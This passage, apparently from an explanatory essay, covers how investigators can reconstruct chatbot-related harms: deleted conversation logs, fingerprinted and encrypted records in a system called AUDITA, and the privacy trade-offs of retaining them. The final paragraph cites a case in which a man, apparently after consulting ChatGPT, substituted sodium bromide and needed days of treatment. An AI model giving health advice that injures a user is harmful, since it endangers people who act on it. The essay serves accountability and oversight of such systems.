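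A replay also needs the conversation log. A user may delete it out of embarrassment, to save space or because it contains something incriminating, and the provider may erase its own copy on a schedule. An investigator should find out who controlled the log and when it disappeared, because a suspicious deletion is some evidence of what the log contained, while an automatic one is almost none. Courts can respond to a missing log by presuming facts against whoever should have kept it. An investigator who only wants to know what happened has to widen the range for the link instead, as AUDITA does after a deletion.

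Providers shouldn't keep every record, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and crimes, and almost none of those conversations will ever matter to an investigation. Sidhu and colleagues want records complete enough to trace how an incident happened, but they also want providers to collect as little sensitive data as possible, and they acknowledge that the two aims conflict. Removing names helps only partly, because attackers can recover sensitive information from anonymized data, according to research they cite.

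AUDITA's design suggests a compromise. Only the fingerprints go into the permanent record, while the messages are encrypted and stored elsewhere. Destroying the key makes a message unreadable without affecting the rest of the record. A chatbot company could similarly keep a fingerprint of each conversation with the date and exact model version, and leave the text with the user. If the user later produced the conversation, anyone could check it against the fingerprint for alterations, which a screenshot doesn't allow. If the user had deleted it, the fingerprint would prove only that a conversation took place. Companies could also preserve the full text for a limited period once somebody reports a serious harm. This would affect few users but would miss harms that nobody connects with a chatbot until later.

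The bromide case shows how late that connection can come. According to *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, the man's doctors learned about ChatGPT only after days of treatment, when he was lucid enough to explain the substitution. If he still had the conversation then, they could have exported it with his permission in a few minutes and compared its date with the date he ordered the sodium bromide.
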